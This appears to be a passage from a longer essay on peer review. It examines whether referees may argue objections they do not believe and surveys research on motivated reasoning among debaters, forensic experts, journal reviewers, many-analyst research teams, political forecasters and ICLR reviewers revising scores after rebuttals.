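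Basu (2024) compares academics with journalists in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, since both face pressure to publish that can distort what they write. This suggests a practical case for Buckwalter's side, because an author who needs publications is poorly placed to judge which of his doubts are worth mentioning.

### Whether a referee may do the same

Most of the arguments for publishing without belief don't apply to a referee's verdict. Zahra's readers can examine her evidence, and other scientists have good reason to attack her hypothesis. But an editor asks for a verdict because he can't fully examine the paper himself, and usually nobody publishes a reply to a referee's report.

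Fleisher distinguishes claims that contribute to a debate from claims meant to add to the evidence that readers can take on trust, as in an encyclopaedia article. He thinks authors should believe the second kind but needn't believe the first. Buckwalter and Plakias both discuss this distinction, and Plakias objects that one sentence can make both kinds of claim, since an expert may dispute a statement that a student accepts. A referee makes both kinds in her report, but she can usually tell them apart. When she writes that an extra teacher might explain the rise in scores, she is inviting the author to answer, but when she writes that the paper is unsound, she is asking the editor to rely on her.

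Barnett's examples support the same conclusion. A referee who presents an objection resembles Gavin on the committee, where others can examine what he says. When she recommends rejection, she is closer to Gavin as governor, especially if the editor usually follows referees' advice. So she should base her recommendation on her overall degree of belief, though she can press an objection she only half believes. She could tell the editor, "I'd still like the author to rule out extra teachers, but I now think the claim is as likely to be true as not."

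A referee also doesn't need to believe a paper's conclusion to recommend it. Zahra's referees doubted her hypothesis and were still right to say she had done her work well. Plakias adds that a referee shouldn't change her verdict if she learns that the author has just published a paper arguing the opposite.

The arrangement works only if a referee can argue hard for an objection without starting to care too much about winning. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, distinguish an adversarial stance, which is taking on the job of arguing against someone, from an adversarial attitude, which is arguing in order to win. They think a cooperative person can take the stance for everybody's benefit, but they admit that the two often go together.

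### Debaters who draw a side by lot

Competitive debating provides the best test of whether people can argue for a claim without coming to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. In each round, the organisers announce a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and assign teams at random to argue for or against it. The debaters have fifteen minutes to prepare and may not do any research. Because they know the assignment is random, they can't take it as a hint about which side is right.

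The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after the fifteen minutes of preparation, and after the debate, which lasted about an hour.

- How probable is a factual statement that would help one side? For the motion on free movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in Europe's passport-free area.
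- How likely is it that the teams supporting the motion will win most of the other debates on it, held at the same time in other rooms? This measures confidence in the case itself and leaves out the debater's opinion of her own skill.
- How would you divide up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause favours a particular side?

For the two questions about probability, the researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who reported a probability of *r* per cent won a cash prize with probability

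$$w = 1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule, honesty pays best. If she thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true and says so, her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If she claims to be certain, it falls to 0.6.

At the start of the tournament, before the debaters had their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they had moved apart:

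| Difference between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity (on a scale of nine steps) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The points are percentage points of probability. The early difference in giving to charity could easily be chance, but the other five differences are statistically significant. The rise in confidence is smaller than it looks, because Schwardmann and colleagues asked about confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the difference before the debate was already 6.9 points.

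If the debaters had updated correctly, the two sides should not have differed on average in their beliefs or confidence. A debater knows that she spent the fifteen minutes looking for points in favour of her side, so finding some should not surprise her or change her mind much. The debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence, so most of each effect must have another cause.

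The researchers found no clear change in the differences between the two groups after an hour of debate, although the debaters could name 25% more arguments for the opposing side afterwards. The estimates are rough. If the debate had halved the difference in factual beliefs, the study would have had only about a four in five chance of detecting it. At the online tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was still 80% as large the next day.

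Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize at the online tournaments between €5 and €50. The difference in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The difference in confidence was 9.0 with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but this comparison is too imprecise to show whether the larger prize did nothing or removed nearly all of the effect.

The larger prize is also a weaker incentive than it sounds, because small errors barely lower the chance of winning it. If the two sides end up about seven points apart, a typical debater has moved about three and a half points from where she would otherwise be. That lowers her chance of winning by about 0.001, worth about six cents when the prize is €50. Schwardmann and colleagues put the loss at about €2 by comparing the debaters with the judges, who answered the same questions without having a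 side, but the judges may have done better simply because they knew more.

Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating showed a difference of about 4 points in factual beliefs, against 10 for the rest, but they were no less biased in their confidence. Before the debates began, the judges, who knew debating well, predicted a confidence bias of 7.7 points. The actual figure at those tournaments was 7.2.

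The effect averaged 0.18 standard deviations across the three measures, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured large effects, and that the laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people were easy to sway. The effect varied widely from motion to motion.

A shift of three or four points would matter only to a referee who was already close to changing her verdict. Her shift might be larger, since she chose her objection, signed a report and may have defended it for weeks. But it might be smaller, since she doesn't have to give a speech or beat anyone.

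The result also weakens Buckwalter's claim that an author's belief is evidence for his conclusion. Buckwalter says an author should believe a claim at some point in the later stages of publishing it. By then the author has spent months arguing for it, far longer than the debaters' fifteen minutes, and may believe it partly for that reason. His belief before he started writing would be better evidence.

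### Bargainers, hired experts and lawyers

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) found that opposing sides disagree more about a case if they learn their roles before reading the evidence. Pairs of participants read the same case file about a motorcycle accident, then negotiated a settlement of the plaintiff's $100,000 claim. They could also earn money by correctly guessing what a judge would award. When participants learned their side before reading the file, the two sides' guesses were about $18,600 apart on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the guesses were about $6,900 apart, and 6% failed to settle. Schwardmann and colleagues report that an exact replication, published in 2019, found effects about half as large.

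A referee can use this when she first reads a paper by writing down how likely she thinks the claim is to be true before she drafts any objections. She will then have a record of her opinion from before she took a side. She can't do this when she reads the rebuttal, because she has already objected by then. She can at least write out the author's best case as fully as her own, since one source of the debaters' bias was that they thought of more arguments for their own side.

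People can also become biased without arguing for anything. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The differences were larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement. Lawyers choosing experts who already leaned their way, as may happen in real cases, can't explain this result, because the researchers assigned the sides.

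A journal referee works for the editor and has no client, so this finding applies more directly to a critic invited by one side of a dispute. But it still suggests that a referee should rely on checks that leave little to her judgement, such as whether the two groups of schools had the same trend.

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2020) found in ten experiments with about 3,100 people that giving people an incentive to argue for someone changed what they believed about that person's character or guilt, and about the punishment he deserved. The effect appeared even when the researchers paid people to form accurate beliefs, and among practising lawyers, whose training tells them to keep advocacy and belief apart. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic, so people can't prevent it by deciding to. Plakias, who cites this work, notes that they trace the idea back to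 Plato's *Gorgias*. Cicero's Antonius prepared his cases by playing the advocate, the opponent and the judge in turn, so he may have been less impartial as judge than he supposed.

These experiments don't show that endorsement is impossible. Ellie could drift from 0.3 to 0.34 and still know that the rival theory is more likely. The drift matters little for her, because her colleagues will judge the hypothesis for themselves. It matters more for a referee, because the editor acts on her opinion. She also can't correct for the drift exactly, since she may know the average effect on debaters but not the size of the effect on her.

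### Assigned and sincere dissent

An editor might try to avoid the problem by asking someone to argue against a paper as a devil's advocate, whom Stevens and Cohen describe as a cooperative arguer who plays the opponent for the sake of the argument. Everybody knows the objections are part of the role, so a devil's advocate has less pride at stake than a critic who believes them. But Melnikoff and Strohminger's results suggest that the advocate's beliefs would shift anyway.

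Listeners may also get less from someone who defends a claim without believing it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate, using three versions of the role. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

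Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) studied this tendency in 201 employees and managers from a range of organisations, who worked in groups of three. They also found that having a member who really favoured a different option reduced the tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. This fits Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who believe them.

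A critic who believes her objections will probably make other people think harder, but she is also more likely to hold on to them when the author answers. If an editor asks a specialist who already doubts the paper to write the objections, he has even more reason to ask someone else for the verdict.

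## Do experts reason towards the conclusions they favour?

Years of study make a specialist a better judge of the evidence than the editor who consults her, but they also give her opinions about what the evidence ought to show. Murrie and colleagues found that forensic experts leaned towards the side they thought had hired them. Most referees have no client, but they have results they expect and results they would like. It is hard to tell whether this distorts their judgement, because a fair expert would also be more suspicious of a surprising result.

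### Expecting a result and wanting it

Suppose the referee of the reading study thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the programme works, and a colleague thinks 0.8. Neither cares which of them is right. Before they see the results, both think there is a 0.5 probability that the study is reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and an unreliable one gets it half the time. The reported result is that the programme worked.

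For the referee, a reliable study had only a 26% chance of reporting this result (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and an unreliable one had a 50% chance. Her probability that the study is reliable should therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.34. For her colleague, a reliable study had a 74% chance of reporting it, so his probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.60. They read the study equally carefully, and they now rightly disagree about how good it is.

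Experts who rate a study more highly because it agrees with them haven't necessarily reasoned badly. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, explain why it is hard to tell whether people rate a study highly because they expected its result or because they wanted it. People mostly believe what they would like to be true, so both usually lead to the same ratings. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that much of the evidence on American attitudes to climate change has a similar ambiguity. Citizens may be rejecting unwelcome facts, or they may want the truth and disagree about which sources to trust.

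The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about facts, points out that someone can update correctly on contrary evidence and still not change sides. Showing that people keep their opinions after reading such evidence is therefore not enough to show that they reason towards the conclusions they favour.

Bayes' rule, however, has no term for how much the referee wants the programme to work, so that desire does not change the likelihood ratio.

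### The death penalty experiment

In a well-known 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students. Half supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found the opposite. The experimenters swapped the results between the two designs for half the students, so that a difference in the quality of the designs could not explain why either side might prefer the study that agreed with it.

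The students rated the studies on a scale from −8 to +8. Supporters found the study that favoured deterrence about three points more convincing than the other, and opponents preferred the contrary study by about two points. Each side found faults in the design of the study that contradicted its view. After reading both studies, the students reported holding their original views more strongly.

Lord, Ross and Lepper did not think the different ratings were a mistake in themselves. They remarked that a physicist would be right to trust a new way of measuring the speed of light if it gave the accepted value, and to reject it if it didn't. They objected that the students then used the evidence, as they had rated it, to strengthen the belief that had guided their ratings.

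The reading study shows how that goes wrong. Suppose a second, independent study of the same kind reports that the programme did not work. The two results cancel out, so the referee should go back to 0.2 and her colleague to 0.8. But suppose the colleague first uses his starting belief to decide that the welcome study is probably reliable (0.60) and the unwelcome one probably isn't (0.34), and then uses those figures to update. He gives the welcome study a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favour of the programme and the unwelcome one a ratio of only about 1.75 against it, and ends up at 0.87. The referee, doing the same, ends up at 0.13. Both have counted their starting opinions twice, so they have moved further apart on evidence that favours neither of them.

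The drift may be smaller than the experiment suggests, because Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Arthur Miller and colleagues found in 1993 that people in such experiments say they have become more extreme, but that comparing their attitudes before and after shows much less sign of it. Alan Jern and colleagues added in 2014 that two people can sometimes correctly move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they hold different background beliefs about what would have produced it. The unequal ratings are the more secure finding, and the one a Bayesian can most easily defend.

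### Judging the methods before seeing the results

Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) separates what people expect from what they want in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Everybody judged the quality of a politically relevant study. Participants also said separately what they believed, such as whether a policy works, and what they wanted, such as whether they supported it. Some judged the study before learning its results, so their ratings could not depend on whether they liked the results. Celniker and Ditto used these ratings as an impartial benchmark.

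Among the people who knew the results, beliefs and wishes each independently shifted the ratings away from the benchmark. The effect of belief may be legitimate, but the effect of wishes is much harder to excuse. Hutmacher and colleagues note that measuring the two separately may not fully untangle them. For example, someone may believe that a policy works because she supports it, in which case part of what looks like belief began as a wish.

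An earlier review, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), estimates the size of the overall effect but does not separate the two causes. It combined experiments in which people judged information that suited or offended their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, which means the ratings of people who liked the information and people who didn't differed by roughly half a standard deviation. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

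These participants were mostly ordinary members of the public, but research on numeracy and scientific knowledge gives little reason to assume that training protects experts. In his dissertation *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), the psychologist Alexander McDiarmid reviews this research and reports that such abilities either made no difference to self-serving evaluation or went along with more of it. People who are good at spotting flaws may use the skill mainly on results they dislike. Hutmacher and colleagues cite other studies in which better scientific reasoning went with less bias, so the question is still open.

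A referee has a particular reason not to rate a study's methods lower because its result surprised her. Researchers disagree about whether an individual may do this, and the arithmetic above suggests that she may. But an editor reads a referee's report alongside his own expectations and those of another referee. If she writes "the methods are weak" when she means "the result surprises me", and he is surprised too, he will count the same surprise twice, or three times if the other referee does the same. She can avoid this by judging the methods before she reads the results, and then telling the editor separately how plausible she finds the conclusion.

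### The same paper with a different ending

Several researchers have sent experts copies of a paper that differ only in their conclusions. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a 1975 example by Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues. Psychologists refereed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. In one version the activists had greater well-being than students who hadn't taken part, and in the other they had less. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists had greater well-being.

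Michael Mahoney's 1977 experiment came closer to ordinary refereeing. He sent a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviour modification, a school of psychology that relies heavily on rewards. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding people for an activity undermines their own interest in it, as many critics of the school believed. Every version described the same procedure, but the results favoured the reviewers' school in some versions and went against it in others.

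On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods about 4.2 on average when the results suited them and 2.4 when they didn't. Their recommendations for publication averaged about 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. Mahoney had also accidentally left a small technical mistake in the manuscript. About seven in ten reviewers who disliked the results noticed it, compared with a quarter of those who liked them. Each version had only about fifteen reviewers, so these figures are rough, but the difference in ratings is large.

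The mistake was real, so the reviewers who found it were right to report it, and an editor reading their reports would have seen nothing improper. The bias was that the other reviewers had not looked as hard. A referee can't detect this bias in herself by checking whether each of her objections is true, so she needs something like Galef's test of imagining the opposite result.

Mahoney's reviewers wanted their school to be right and also had reasons to expect it, so his experiment can't separate the effects of desire and expectation. Two experiments that Jonathan Koehler published in 1993 come closer. In the first, advanced science students read background material on invented scientific questions, which led them to form weak or strong beliefs about the answers. They then judged studies that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. The students can't have been attached to any answer beforehand,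 yet they rated the agreeing studies higher, especially when their beliefs were strong. In the second, parapsychologists and sceptics judged studies of extrasensory perception, and they also rated research that agreed with them higher.

Koehler compared this pattern with a Bayesian model and concluded that it might be defensible. In the model of the reading study, a sceptic who gives telepathy a probability of 0.01 should lower her estimate that a study is reliable from 0.5 to 0.18 if it reports telepathy, and raise it to 0.64 if it doesn't. But Koehler also gave reasons why scientists should not judge evidence this way.

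He also found that agreement affected broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, more than specific ones, such as whether the researchers had adequately randomised people into groups. A referee's opinions have less room to influence her answers to specific questions. If she answers ten such questions favourably and still feels that the methods are poor, she should suspect that she is reacting to the conclusion.

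Two later experiments suggest that the problem persists. Henning Finseraas and colleagues (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between the majority population and minorities. The researchers all saw the same design, but rated it higher when the conclusion supported a left-liberal position. In *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023), 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated their agreement with statements by prominent economists. The experimenters attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one, or nobody. Participants agreed less when the named source was less mainstream or when no source was named, although 82% of them said that one should judge a statement only by its content.

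If the economists had used the names only as evidence of who is usually right, they should have felt less sure of their judgements without a name, and specialists in the topic should have relied on the name less than others did. Javdani and Chang found neither, and conclude that bias towards authority or ideology explains the results better. Abramowitz and Finseraas had no comparable check, so some of what they measured may have been honest surprise.

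### Seventy-one teams and one question

The experiments so far are about judging other people's research, but experts can also favour a conclusion while producing their own. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, made it possible to look for this by giving many research teams the same survey data and asking them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefit. The teams reproduced an earlier study, which had found no effect, and then extended it as they thought best.

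Borjas and Breznau went back to these records, which cover 158 researchers in 71 teams. Before any analysis, the organisers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (toughest) to 6 (most relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members chose 5 or 6. They counted any other team as anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2, and as moderate if none did. There were 31 pro-immigration teams, 31 moderate ones and 9 anti-immigration ones.

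The teams reported 1,253 statistical models. The organisers made the results comparable by converting each into the change in the probability that a person supports the programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Although the teams used the same data, the estimate was a fall of 7 points at the 10th percentile and a rise of 5 at the 90th.

The average estimate was +1.4 points from pro-immigration teams, −0.8 from moderate teams and −1.9 from anti-immigration teams, so the extremes were only 3.3 points apart. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, statistical skill, experience of the topic and team size, that gap grew to 8.5 points. The standard error was 3.1 points, so the plausible range is roughly 2 to 15 points.

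They traced most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey's questions about jobs, health, housing and so on into one measure;
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the net number arriving each year;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have much in common;
- whether to include all the countries available;
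- whether to add the survey of 2016.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau replaced each model's estimate with the average for all the models that used the same combination. This left a gap of 5.8 points, 68% of the full 8.5. Under another measure of a team's ideology, the choices accounted for 54% of the gap. No single choice mattered much. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

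This calculation probably overstates how much the five choices explain. If only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is that team's own average, so the choices will seem to explain the team's results whatever caused them. With 58 combinations among 71 teams, this may have happened often.

The study is better at separating expectation from preference. The organisers had also asked the researchers what they expected to find. About 55% thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes, and 37% expected no effect. In the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), the correlation between this expectation and the researchers' views on immigration law is −0.08, which is close to zero. Adjusting for the expectation changes the gap only from 0.085 to 0.084. If the gap is real, it seems to come from what researchers wanted rather than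 what they expected.

However, people who want looser immigration laws may not want this particular answer. A commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* mentions libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for welfare programmes. Those friends would welcome a negative estimate.

Four or five other participants had also scored each research design from a written description, without knowing the results or whose design it was. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above the average, while anti-immigration teams scored 0.03 above it and pro-immigration teams 0.33 below it. Reviewers may be able to recognise the kind of design that produces unusual results without seeing those results. But Borjas and Breznau point out that the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional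 design could still give a result closer to the truth.

### Two readings of the same teams

The earlier paper by Breznau and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from these data, that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. Nate Breznau co-led that project and is an author of both papers. Borjas and Breznau say that the earlier analysis held constant the choices through which ideology affects results. Suppose that authors who want the reading programme to succeed pick the comparison group that makes it look most effective. Anyone who compares their results only with those of other authors who picked the same group will find no difference and miss the bias.

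This is a good argument against the earlier analysis, but it doesn't show that the new one is right. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge several weaknesses. The organisers had not designed the project to test for ideology, and nobody could assign researchers their politics at random. Only nine teams were anti-immigration. Some researchers may have hidden their opposition to immigration, since the organisers would see their answers.

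The dependence on discipline is more troubling. If every team counts equally and nothing is adjusted for, the gap is about 5 points with a standard error of 3, which could easily be chance. Adjusting for discipline alone doubles the gap to about 10. That adjustment may be justified, since sociologists and economists learn different methods and also tend to have different politics. But if the relationship is clear only after adjusting for discipline, the finding depends on that being the right adjustment.

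Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute this point. They reproduced the published figures but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. When a team is the only one in its category, the regression can attribute anything unusual about the team to the category, so the team no longer counts for or against an effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to bring the four teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and the weights from the 2022 paper.

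Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the critics have produced no new evidence that calls for a correction, and that the charge of a coding error is "simply false". They also ran 883 alternative analyses and found a significant effect, at the lenient 10% level, in 88% of them. According to the blog post on the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found one in only three, the original model and two close variants. Neither count settles the dispute, because each side decided which variations were reasonable enough to include.

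A deliberate way of grouping disciplines is not an error in the ordinary sense, so Borjas and Breznau may be right to reject that word. But if a result depends on how the analysis treats four teams out of 71, it is weak evidence for a general claim about researchers. It is safer to conclude that defensible choices can lead from the same data to almost any answer, which nobody disputes. That leaves plenty of room for researchers' preferences to influence their results, whether or not they did so here.

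Borjas and Breznau describe how researchers could reach the conclusions they favour without deliberately choosing methods that produce them. Analysis takes time, and a researcher who reaches a result that makes a good story has less reason to keep looking. In the reading study, the researcher could have stopped at the first comparison group that showed what he expected, without knowing what the next one would have shown. A referee can guard against this by asking him for the comparisons he did not run.

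### What psychologists did when the replications came in

Because the immigration dispute is politically contested, a fairer test of how scientists treat unwelcome evidence may be how they respond when someone repeats a famous experiment in their own field. McDiarmid counts 51 prominent psychology findings that three large projects tried to repeat in many laboratories at once, and 55% held up.

McDiarmid studied 1,096 psychologists in two stages. In the first, they read summaries of original studies that other researchers were about to repeat. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Some also learned how the replications would work and predicted how various outcomes would change their minds. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again. He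 then used each person's earlier answers to calculate how far that person should have moved if they followed Bayes' rule and trusted the replication.

The psychologists updated their beliefs substantially in the right direction, and by about as much as they had predicted. They updated less than the model advised, whether the evidence should have raised their confidence or lowered it. McDiarmid and colleagues found no sign that people with a personal investment in a finding updated less, or that psychologists became more critical of a replication's methods when that would have protected their existing beliefs. People who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more. In their commentary *Can scientists change their minds?*, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) also stress that personal investment did not undermine the updating.

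Updating too little on both good and bad news doesn't look like wishful thinking, which should slow people down only when the news is bad. It could be a general tendency to stay too close to a first opinion, or reasonable caution. Suppose a psychologist gives an effect a probability of 0.7. A large replication would miss the effect only 5% of the time if it existed, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if it didn't. If the replication finds nothing and she trusts it completely, she should drop to 0.11. But if she thinks there is a one in four chance that something in the new procedure would have hidden the effect, she should drop only to about 0.40. By the model's standard she is too stubborn, although she has combined her beliefs correctly.

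McDiarmid addressed this difficulty by asking when the doubts appeared, because doubts about a replication's procedure are more credible if a person had them before knowing the result. His psychologists did not find new faults in the replications that had gone against them, whereas Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done so with the manuscript they disliked. But Mahoney's reviewers were defending the central doctrine of their school, while most of the psychologists were reading about other people's experiments.

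Another study found that scientists made the opposite error and adjusted their beliefs too much. *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a conference abstract, describes 214 scientists who took part in one or more of six replication projects, each spread over many laboratories. They stated how strongly they believed in the original effect, and how large they thought it was, before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing everyone's. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the effect fell sharply, almost regardless of the size of the effect they had measured.

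A single laboratory's failure to reach significance usually justifies a smaller drop in confidence. Suppose an effect, if real, is 0.4 standard deviations, and a laboratory tests fifty people in each of two groups. It would get a non-significant result about half the time if the effect were real and about 95% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is a little over one half, so a scientist who thought the effect was 70% likely to be real should lower that only to about 55%. A steep drop can be right when results from dozens of laboratories come in together.

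It is unclear which of the two findings describes scientists better, partly because the studies used different measures. The 214 had also chosen to repeat other people's experiments, so they may have been more doubtful of the originals, or readier to give them up, than psychologists in general. But neither group seems to have reasoned towards a favoured conclusion. One gave the evidence too little weight, and the other gave it too much or treated "not significant" as "no effect". A referee can make either mistake without being attached to her verdict, and she can avoid the second by asking how large the effect was and how precisely the author measured it.

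### Forecasters who were nearly right

Replications give a clear result on a narrow question, but experts on politics have to judge large theories by events that happen only once, so they have much more freedom to reinterpret the evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 such experts over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

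For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked experts before the event how confident they were in their own view of a country or a conflict, how likely a given outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct. He could then use these figures to calculate how confident each expert should be afterwards. For example, an expert might be 70% confident in his theory, which makes a certain war 80% likely, while the rival theory makes it 30% likely. If there is no war, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, and his confidence should fall to 40%.

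Experts whose forecasts came true readily became more confident. Those whose forecasts failed lowered their confidence by less than their own probability estimates required. Tetlock sorted their explanations for the failure into types. Some experts said that the conditions for the forecast had never arisen, or that an outside shock had upset everything. Others said that they were wrong only about the timing, or that the predicted event had very nearly happened. Someone who had expected Canada to break up could point out that Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point. Others decided that politics is too unpredictable for one outcome to prove anything, or that they had made the right mistake, because underestimating a danger would have been worse.

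Any of these can be true. A vote that close is weaker evidence against a forecaster than a landslide would be. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used such arguments far more when their forecasts had failed than when they had succeeded. Experts who were right about Canada by one percentage point were also nearly wrong, but they rarely said so. Daniel Kahneman noticed a similar readiness to explain away results among researchers who had agreed beforehand on a test.

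An excuse can let an expert keep much of his confidence in a theory. Suppose the expert on the war decides, once peace has held, that his theory had really made war only 50% likely. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.5/0.7, and he can remain about 63% confident in the theory, when his original figures would have left him at 40%. He may sincerely believe the new figure. Tetlock found that experts also misremembered their old forecasts, recalling higher probabilities for what happened than they had actually given.

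Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their politics. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the hedgehog, who knows one big thing, and the fox, who knows many things. Hedgehogs, who explained events through one large theory, made less accurate forecasts than foxes and changed their minds less when they were wrong. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for defences the hedgehogs could offer, such as having deliberately erred on the side of caution. The adjustments narrowed the gap but did not close it.

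Tetlock could catch these revisions only because he had the experts' earlier figures in writing. Before drafting any objections, a referee could write down her opinion of the paper and how often she would expect reassuring earlier test scores from a good author and from one with no real finding. If the scores arrive and she starts to think that anybody could have produced them, she can compare that thought with her written estimates. She may still have a good reason to change the estimates, such as a fault in the records that she could not have foreseen.

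## Do reviewers change their assessments, and do the changes make them more accurate?

For some computer science conferences, researchers now have a record of the score each reviewer gave a paper before and after the author replied, like the record Tetlock had of his experts.

### How review works at ICLR

The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview. Each paper usually gets three to five reviewers, who describe its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions, and give it an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 the possible ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it, and 8 a clear accept. ICLR then releases all the reviews at once. Over the next two weeks or so the authors reply, and the reviewers can answer them, read one another's reports and change their ratings. A senior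 reviewer called an area chair weighs all this and recommends a decision. ICLR accepts a little under a third of the papers.

OpenReview displays only the latest rating, so researchers who want the original must copy it when ICLR releases the reviews. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) did this for 2024 and 2025 in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collecting both ratings for about 73,000 reviews.

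### How often reviewers change a score

Reviewers left 81% of the ratings unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and lowered about 1% each year. The average increase in 2025 was 1.7 points. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold.

Each paper has about four reviews, so changes to a quarter of the ratings can affect many papers. Half of the ICLR 2025 papers had a higher average rating after the discussion than before. ICLR accepted 56% of those papers, compared with 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% by average rating before the discussion dropped out of it afterward.

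Many authors withdraw their papers after seeing low ratings, which leaves reviewers little reason to reconsider. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, excluded withdrawn papers and found that reviewers left 69% of their ratings unchanged in 2025, down from 81% in 2023.

Reviewers for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, changed their scores about as often. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) found that 29.7% of the overall scores in a dataset of 3,006 of its reviews changed after the rebuttal. Most changes were only half a point, but about two thirds of those half-point changes were at a boundary where they could change the paper's recommendation.

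Changes were rarer in the first large study of this kind. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) examined 3,870 reviews from another language-processing conference, ACL 2018, and found that about 13% of the scores had changed. Reviewers lowered scores about as often as they raised them (248 lowered, 245 raised).

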